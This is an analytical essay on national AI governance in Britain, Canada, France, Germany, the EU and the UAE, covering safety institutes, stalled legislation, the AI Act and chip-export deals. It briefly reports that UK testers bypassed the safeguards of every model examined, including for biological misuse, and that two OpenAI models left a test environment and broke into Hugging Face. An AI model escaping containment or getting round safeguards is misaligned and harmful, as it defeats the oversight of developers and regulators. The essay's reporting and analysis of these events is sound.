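The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and gave it £100 million. That October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor the technology's risks and report its findings worldwide. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* predicted that neither the institute nor Sunak's upcoming summit at Bletchley Park would produce new international regulation, but that both could be important first steps. The US and China both signed the summit's declaration on AI safety, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes as the first major international statement on the subject that both countries had backed.

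In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus more towards crime and national security. By then it had about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, many of whom had worked at leading AI companies. Its present budget is harder to determine. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, mentions another £500 million in the latest Budget, but that sum also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

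Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In its first months, several leading developers did not let it test new models before release. By late 2024, it and its American counterpart had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institute publishes many of its results and, since 2024, has made its testing software available for free.

In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the safeguards were improving. Testers needed about ten minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. Developers sell the same models all over the world, so when a company fixes a weakness that British testers found, users in other countries are safer too.

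The institute has also given its own government unwelcome warnings. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and he had the letter published the next day. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the institute's directors wrote that nobody knows how to make a model act consistently as its developers intend, and that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Few other governments could have produced their own equivalent of the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, which explains how companies use AI to build better AI, why this could outpace safety testing, and what evidence would help governments follow it.

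Other states soon copied the institute. The United States announced its own within days of Sunak's announcement, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France followed by early 2025. Ten members, including the EU and Kenya, formed an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Singapore is a member even though V-Dem doesn't classify it as a democracy, so the idea wasn't limited to democracies.

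The institute is strong evidence of safety research, one of the five signs of prosocial conduct, because Britain pays for work that other countries can use. Burnham has also been fairly open about a failure in the government's systems. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI had probably assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, although the investigation had not finished.

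### The bill that never arrived

Britain has done much less to bind developers. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies building the most powerful models, and it won the election that July. The new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme, but no bill followed.

Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) says the expected date for the bill kept slipping, until Labour sources suggested it might appear in May 2026. It attributes part of the caution to Donald Trump's return to office, which made ministers wary of rules that might soon diverge from American priorities. The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, repeatedly tried to add AI rules to a data bill, but the government used its majority in the elected House of Commons to remove them.

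No AI bill appeared in May 2026. That autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain hardly needed one. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A lawyer Breese quotes thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not ban training. Even that risk may be small for models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

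In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power. Regulators can't test a system before its release or stop a release they consider too dangerous. British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, so it places far more of the burden on the user than on the company that designed the system. If the institute found a serious danger, it could warn the developer, ministers and the public, but it could not order the developer to act. A company could also respond to an awkward finding by withholding its next model from the institute.

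The Joint Committee on Human Rights' full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), credits the government with important steps on national security risks. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, face recognition in public places and software that profiles prisoners. Selectorate theory would predict that elected politicians press hardest on harms like these, which affect people in Britain.

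The government replied on 20 November that existing specialist regulators should continue to handle AI. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and their representatives had told the committee in February that they needed more money and closer cooperation. On 30 November, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He gave no timetable for the bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

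### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants those principles to take the form of a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree at its summit in November 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. It has four parts:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
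- companies direct AI towards uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. He has also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He conceded to MPs that governments might have to start work on safeguards before the 2027 summit because the technology is moving so fast.

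Burnham justified the plan partly by saying that AI's "future must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". But the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. It also works by consensus and can't enforce what its members agree. Canada got its landmine treaty under rules that let a two-thirds majority overrule objectors, but in the G20 either the United States or China could block or weaken a text. Leaving either country out would defeat the purpose, because their companies build the leading models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI but needs both countries to take part.

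For now the compact is a proposal, and by the five signs it is weak evidence of restraint. It would be much stronger evidence if Britain wrote the four parts into law. Google DeepMind, which does much of its work in London, would then have to obey them.

Companies have made new voluntary promises in the meantime. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have signed ten "Dumfries House Principles". The Ditchley Foundation, a charity, drafted the principles, which followed a meeting called by King Charles III. The agreement is hard to credit to British elections, since a hereditary monarch and a charity arranged it.

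### Canada's lost law

Canada came closer than Britain to passing a law. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and notify a minister if one caused serious harm. Companies could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. But the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and the official enforcing it would have worked under the minister responsible for promoting industry.

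The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, says that industry dominated the consultation and that civil society groups and workers had no part in it, which contributed to years of controversy. The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended at the request of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who also announced that he would resign. His successor, Mark Carney, won an election that April and did not revive the bill. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

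Canada opened a safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The money came from a C$2.4 billion AI package, most of which was for computing power. The institute gets about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what Britain's was getting in 2025. It mostly funds research and joins other institutes' tests.

Canadian diplomacy has been more ambitious. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deploying a model. It also asks UN members to consider a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Carney was among the first to sign. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) notes that the United States was rejecting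 any push for regulation at the time. Carney has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

On 9 November Canada also signed a declaration in Paris with Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. Ten companies signed too, including Cohere, the Canadian developer that had come last in SaferAI's ratings. They committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment will have little effect on Cohere in Canada until Canada gives an authority the power to set such standards.

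Britain was not on either list of signatories when the organisers published them. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that Burnham was under pressure to join the Finnish and Norwegian call. He instead offered Britain as an "honest broker" in a UN speech where he also called it America's closest ally, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Three days after the Paris declaration, Britain signed a separate statement with Norway on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So Burnham was willing to work with one of the governments behind the call. He may have kept Britain off the lists to preserve Washington's trust, or he may just have wanted a British initiative.

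### Did democracy produce this conduct?

There is little sign that voters or their representatives were asking for something like the British institute, which makes it less likely that democratic accountability produced it. According to the history by Ritchie and colleagues, parliamentary committees before 2020 worried mainly about bias and manipulation. A Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London in 2018, but it thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. As late as July 2022, the government was telling regulators to concentrate on high risks and leave hypothetical ones aside. Ministers changed course within months of ChatGPT's release, with no election in between.

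Voters have asked more clearly for a law, but neither country has passed one. In a poll cited by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, 85 per cent of Canadians wanted AI regulation. In the United Kingdom, Labour won an election on a manifesto that promised it. Political scientists would expect Labour to lose support for breaking such a promise, which they call an audience cost, but that risk evidently wasn't enough to make the government produce a bill in more than two years.

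Parliamentary scrutiny has made the gap easy to see. A parliamentary committee established that the institute had no legal powers, the government had to reply, and MPs could ask the prime minister in public what had happened to his bill. Similarly, with biological weapons, democratic institutions helped outsiders learn what a government was doing but did not reliably change what it did.

Administrative capacity helps explain why the British institute is good. London had many AI researchers, partly because of DeepMind, and the government could pay to hire them. But Canada also has an able civil service and some of the field's most eminent scientists. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition that began the current boom, and Yoshua Bengio works in Montreal. The large difference between the two institutes therefore seems to reflect choice more than ability.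 Britain's treatment of its other regulators also suggests this, since ministers built one very capable body and left the rest short of resources.

Individuals probably explain much of the timing. Sunak took a personal interest in AI risk, and Henry de Zoete, one of his advisers on it, now directs the institute. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told *The Wall Street Journal* that when he texted Carney about the September call, he got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a decision the two leaders made by text, and neither parliament was involved. Carney's proposed body also resembles the Financial Stability Board, an international group he once chaired. However, the British institute has lasted under three prime ministers from two parties, so it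 no longer depends on one leader's enthusiasm. It has also survived a change in American policy, which counts against the idea that Britain's safety work simply follows Washington's.

### How much the restraint costs

The September call offers a rough test of whether signing depends on regime type or mainly on how little a country gives up by signing. Leaders from twenty countries signed the version that Finland published. By V-Dem's classification, fourteen are democracies and five are autocracies: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The other, Kenya, is close to the line between the two. About 16 per cent of the world's democracies signed, compared with about 5 per cent of its autocracies, which fits the belief that democracies are more willing to support shared rules.

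But two Nordic governments organised the call, and eleven of the fourteen democracies that signed are European. Outside Europe, five autocracies signed and only three democracies did (Australia, Canada and South Africa). The pattern could reflect whom the organisers know best. None of the twenty countries hosts a frontier developer, and the text is not binding, so none of them gave up much by signing.

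Having little to lose is a better explanation for Britain and Canada's declarations than for their lack of binding laws. If they had nothing to lose, they could have passed strict rules years ago and let American companies bear the burden. Narayan's argument makes their inaction more puzzling, because Britain would have given up almost nothing by banning the building of something that nobody there can build.

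The main risk of passing a binding law is probably American retaliation. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a study that found 260 complaints from ten technology lobby groups to American trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Canada was among the most frequent targets. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A law that constrained American AI developers could provoke a similar response, while a declaration or a testing institute is much less likely to. This would explain why both countries have readily supported research and diplomacy but have not imposed duties on developers.

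Part of the evidence for this is timing. Labour made its promise while Joe Biden was president and hesitated after Trump returned to office, but it also had other reasons to delay, including a long dispute over copyright. Canada's bill was in trouble well before then.

The Manchester Compact should provide a better test. If Washington rejects it and Britain still passes a law allowing it to block the release of a dangerous model from DeepMind or an American company, neither low cost nor the American alliance could easily explain the decision. Public pressure for the law beforehand would be good evidence that democratic accountability produced it. If the compact fails and ministers go back to waiting for international agreement, American pressure will look like the better explanation for Britain's lack of a law.

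## France, Germany and the EU AI Act: rules that touch domestic companies

France and Germany, unlike Britain and Canada, have binding law on AI models because they are subject to European Union law, although their governments tried to keep such rules out of it. In 2023 each had a young company that hoped to compete with OpenAI: Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both countries remained liberal democracies throughout, so a change of regime cannot explain any change in their policies as those companies rose and fell.

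### What the Act requires of model developers

The AI Act became law in 2024 and mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. It exempts military systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, published by the European Commission (the EU's executive), lists two levels of duties. Every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents.

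According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying six by the model's parameters (its adjustable values) and by the tokens (fragments of text) it is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10^25 and fall under the stricter rules. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as the technology changes.

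The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign the code must still show in some other way that it meets the legal duties.

### The reversal of 2023

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how they were added. In 2022, before Mistral existed, France chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, and under France the Council proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk uses. Cédric O, then the French minister for digital affairs, also said in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if Europe's rules ended up different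 from America's.

In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for all foundation models, an earlier name for much the same thing. On 24 October negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission moved towards a tiered system, with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models, most of which were American. France, Germany and Italy objected at a Council meeting on 9 November, and the next day the Parliament's negotiators walked out of the talks together. Spain, which by then chaired the Council, no longer had a clear negotiating mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that on that day he would have given the proposal at most a 10 per cent chance of passing.

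France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They supported the Act's rules on uses of AI but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models. Instead, each developer would publish a model card describing details such as the model's size, intended use, limitations and safety tests, and a governance body could check the cards. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", but developers would face no penalties at first. Penalties could follow only if, after an observation period, developers had repeatedly broken the code of conduct without correcting the problem, and a further assessment had considered how best to respond.

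The paper also rejected any division into tiers, even though tiers would have spared the governments' own small companies the strictest duties. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, their reason was that customers might trust European models less if only the large American ones had to meet the higher standard. Mistral presumably also hoped to build models big enough for the upper tier.

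By then O was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and its main lobbyist. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's access to policymakers. Mistral had 22 employees, yet its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department within about two months of its founding and dined with President Emmanuel Macron. The founder of Dust, another French start-up at the dinner, wrote that he had never before made a suggestion one week and heard the state announce it the next. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its investors included SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's largest companies (Fortune, 2023).

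Meetings alone don't prove that the companies changed anyone's mind. But in lobbying papers that the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate applications, not models, and German ministers then argued the same. The French reversal also suggests influence, though ChatGPT's release changed the debate everywhere between 2022 and 2023, and a country chairing the Council is supposed to broker agreement instead of pressing its own case.

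### The compromise

The Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The final law includes the binding duties the Parliament wanted and some of the methods proposed in the joint paper.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, without tiers | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk |
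| Legal form | Binding duties | Codes of conduct and model cards | Binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines, but only from August 2026 |

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers faced no fines for the first year, rather like the joint paper's observation period. Negotiators also dropped much of what the Parliament had wanted for ordinary models, including checks on fundamental rights. The law exempts many open models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, which suited Mistral, then best known for models that anyone could download. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder was satisfied too.

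The French and German governments took longer to support the Act. Macron said on 11 December that the EU's plan to regulate AI was "not a good idea", according to Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). Later that month, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, complained that the strict hurdles for large models would put newcomers at a disadvantage, according to Akin Gump's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* (2023).

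German coalition politics then settled the matter. Wissing belonged to the smallest party in a three-party government, and Bertuzzi (2024) reported that the coalition partners' support for the law left Wissing isolated. He gave way at the end of January 2024, after his ministry asked the Commission to clarify that the law did not apply to AI in medical devices.

His decision mattered because a law of this kind is blocked in the Council if at least four states, together holding more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, withhold their support. Germany, France, Italy and Austria, the countries with known reservations, had about 49 per cent between them. Without Germany, the other three had about 30 per cent and were one state short. France, the last holdout, dropped its opposition after winning conditions on business secrets and paperwork, according to Foo. On 2 February all 27 governments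 voted in favour, including Hungary's, which V-Dem classed as an electoral autocracy.

### From models to machinery

By January 2025 Europe's hopes of building frontier AI models rested on Mistral. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models. The AI Act's duties on models had not yet taken effect, so the cost of complying with them can't have caused this, though the prospect of regulation may have discouraged some investors. The German government kept pressing for looser rules but shifted its focus to those for high-risk systems, which affect far more German companies.

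At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The French minister Anne Le Hénanff said that "we simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate" (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, wanted companies to build products first and then check carefully that they were safe. The next day the Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

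In April 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the Hanover industrial fair to push for an exemption for industrial AI "where possible", according to Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). Four days later, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had refused to weaken the rules on industrial AI, putting them in open conflict with the Parliament, which wanted weaker rules. The two sides had swapped positions since 2023. They compromised on 7 May. Where the Act overlaps with the EU's machinery law, machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, and the machinery law will cover AI safety instead, as IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* explains.

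The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new schedule for those rules.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
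| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

France and Germany had asked for a twelve-month delay, and the EU postponed the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months. This delayed protection for job applicants and borrowers, while the systemic-risk rules, which cover catastrophic risks from advanced models, stayed on schedule. Short electoral horizons would be expected to lead elected governments to do the opposite, dealing with visible harms at home and putting off distant dangers. The effect on domestic companies explains the choice better, because the high-risk rules affect companies all over Europe, while the systemic-risk rules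 mostly affect American ones.

### What the Commission enforces now

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and restrict access to the European market. It can also fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's institute has more staff but no legal powers.

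The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, backed by two members of the Parliament, call for full enforcement. The groups warn that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about their own models, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

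One episode supports that warning. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. National authorities, which share responsibility for the high-risk rules, have been slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point.

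The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Mistral, Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

The two European companies that lobbied hardest against binding duties have signed a code for meeting them, while one of the richest American companies has not. This is some evidence that the Act reaches domestic companies. An order or a fine against Mistral would be stronger evidence. The questions about incidents went to American companies, which is unsurprising, since the incidents that made headlines were theirs.

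### Were France and Germany right to object?

Both governments argued that binding duties on models would be out of proportion to the risk, because the danger comes mainly from how people use a model. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and governments ban the malware without regulating the language. Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more. For a developer with annual sales of €50 million, the maximum fine of €15 million would be 30 per cent of sales.

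The comparison with C is weak in two ways. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or repair a fault, so rules for applications alone would put the burden on businesses less able to meet it. Models can also now do damage before they become products. The Hugging Face break-in began in a developer's own tests, which rules for applications would not have covered. Officials had no such case to consider in 2023, which makes their view more understandable, though critics were already warning about risks in the models themselves.

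Dependence on American suppliers is a more serious argument for protecting Mistral. After the Berlin summit, France and Germany told other governments in a note that Europe's reliance on a few international providers threatens its security and democratic institutions (Council of the European Union, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty*, 2025). A strong European developer would give governments an alternative if Washington or an American company cut off access. Other democracies might benefit too, so protecting Mistral wasn't necessarily selfish.

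But looser rules are a poorly targeted way to help European companies, since they apply to foreign ones as well. Members of the Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that the omnibus would ultimately benefit American technology giants. Within weeks of the vote in February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and agreed to distribute Mistral's models. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing doesn't show that it was, but the deal weakened the claim that lighter rules would make Europe independent.

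The doubts about regulating early were most justified for the high-risk rules, because companies cannot follow unfinished standards. They were less justified for models, where the joint paper proposed relying on voluntary codes. Mistral, one of the companies the governments wanted to trust, has since failed to publish the safety framework it voluntarily promised in Seoul.

### Who overruled the two governments

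It is much harder for an autocracy's institutions to impose rules on a favoured company when the ruler objects, although an autocrat who wants such rules can decree them more quickly than the EU did. Macron publicly called the EU's rules a mistake, but less than three years later they were enforceable against Mistral. The elected Parliament had refused to drop the duties on models, and Germany's coalition government could not stay united behind the minister who opposed them. Both outcomes depended on politicians being able to defy a head of government without losing their jobs.

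Civil society had less visible influence. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments not to bow to industry, in a statement carried by ANSA (*France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act*, 2023). Corporate Europe Observatory published its account of the lobbying in March 2024. As with earlier dangerous technologies, outsiders could discover what the companies had done, but too late to change the text. Organised industries did better. Europe's creative sector lobbied for openness about training data, and two of the three duties on every model provider, the copyright policy and the summary of training material, serve its interests. This fits well with Genovese's theory of climate policy, in which democracy magnifies the influence of whichever industries organise.

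Courts had almost no part in making these rules, but they help enforce them. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, and the Commission can sue a government there for failing to apply the law. The Commission supervises model providers itself, so France cannot quietly exempt Mistral.

The credit belongs partly to the EU's structure, not just to democracy. Neither France nor Germany has binding national rules on general-purpose models, and there is no sign that their own parliaments would have acted alone. Most other member states had no company like Mistral or Aleph Alpha, so they had little to lose by supporting strict rules. The rival explanation, that governments regulate when they have no developer to protect, would also predict that these states would outvote the few that had one. American pressure explains less. France and Germany resisted the rules on models while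 Joe Biden was president and introducing his own AI safety measures, and the Commission began enforcing them under Donald Trump, who opposes international regulation.

The delay to the high-risk rules suggests that this protection depends largely on who bears the cost. Those rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers in every member state, and within nine months of the Commission's proposal, governments and the Parliament agreed to postpone them. If advanced models become as important to industry across Europe as Mistral is to France, the majority that had little to lose in 2024 will be much smaller.

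## The United Arab Emirates and Singapore: wealthy states that are not liberal democracies

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together, because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". The political scientists Marie-Eve Desrosiers and Nic Cheeseman think he misjudged who the middle powers are. In *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers* (2026), they argue that many are authoritarian and more likely to erode shared norms than to defend them. In *Why middle-powers will not save the international "rules based order"*, they count nine middle powers that were authoritarian or in severe democratic decline in 2000, and fifteen in 2023, about a third of the total.

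If they are right, excluding autocracies from decisions about AI could make AI safer even if democracies' own behavior does not improve. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore are a good test because both are rich, have effective administrations and invest heavily in AI, and V-Dem classes both as autocracies.

### The case against authoritarian middle powers

Desrosiers and Cheeseman's book *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers* (2026) draws on selectorate theory but adds that autocrats have more to lose than a prime minister who can run again after a defeat, because they risk prison, exile or death if deposed. Autocrats therefore use foreign policy mainly to stay in power, which makes it more short-sighted and less predictable. This contradicts the idea that secure autocrats can plan further ahead than elected leaders.

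Their main examples are in the Middle East. Turkey sent forces into Syria four times between 2016 and 2020. After a failed coup in 2016, it also cancelled more than 230,000 passports to stop suspected opponents from travelling. Saudi Arabia led an air campaign in Yemen that killed many civilians, and agreed with Qatar and Kuwait not to shelter opponents of one another's governments. The UAE has been accused of sending weapons and money to the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia. At the United Nations, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have worked together to weaken language on democracy and political rights.

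This is good evidence that some authoritarian middle powers do serious harm abroad, but weaker evidence of what is typical. The book lists Singapore as an authoritarian middle power but hardly uses it in the argument. It also lists South Korea as a middle power moving away from democracy, although Astralis Foundation counts South Korea among the democracies that should help shape AI. None of the book's main examples is about AI.

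Imran Bayoumi extended the argument to AI in *Why Today's Global Disorder Rewards Authoritarians* (Journal of Democracy, August 2026). He thinks autocratic middle powers benefit most from a divided world because they can bargain with both the United States and China. In July alone, the UAE secured access to advanced American chips, and Kazakhstan became the first country to join both great powers' flagship AI initiatives. Democracies such as Canada and South Korea have less room to bargain because they built their trade and defence around the United States. He added in an ECPS interview the next month (*Imran Bayoumi*, 2026) that weaker international institutions make it easier for states to defy established rules.

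Bayoumi explains why autocracies may gain influence over AI, but not how they would use it. The UAE is also a doubtful example of a country hedging between the United States and China, because it got its chips after moving closer to Washington. Analysts disagree about how much choice it had. Selfe (2026), in *In the Middle East and North Africa, America and China Converge*, expects the region's middle powers to keep hedging. RUSI's *Middle Powers and the Illusion of a Post-America Middle East* argues that the U.S.-Israeli war with Iran, which began in February 2026, exposed how limited the Gulf states' independence is.

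### How the UAE got its chips

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. Its most important AI organisations belong to the state or have close ties to the ruling family. G42 builds data centres and AI products. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser and a brother of the president. The Technology Innovation Institute develops the Falcon models, including one for Arabic that it released in May 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. Abu Dhabi also has a university devoted to AI.

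The United Arab Emirates has the money and energy for very large data centres, but only the United States can supply the best chips in large numbers, as Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out. American officials feared that the Emirati company G42, which had worked with the Chinese company Huawei, would let China use the chips. Since 2024 they have attached conditions to chip sales, though these conditions have changed a good deal.

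| Date | What the UAE gained | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A $1.5 billion investment in G42 by Microsoft | G42 removes Chinese equipment and gives security assurances |
| November 2025 | Export licences for enough Nvidia chips to fill a 100-megawatt data centre | Investment in the United States, and strict security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Chips without individual licences for the government and approved companies | American approval of each company, and American ownership of G42 within about nine months |

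President Joe Biden's administration supported the Microsoft deal, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, and then drew up a worldwide rule on chip exports. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* notes that the rule limited sales to Estonia and Poland as well as to the Gulf, so Washington was not basing the limits on regime type. President Donald Trump's administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before he toured the Gulf and announced a series of chip deals. Crucial details of the deals remained undisclosed, or perhaps undecided, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*.

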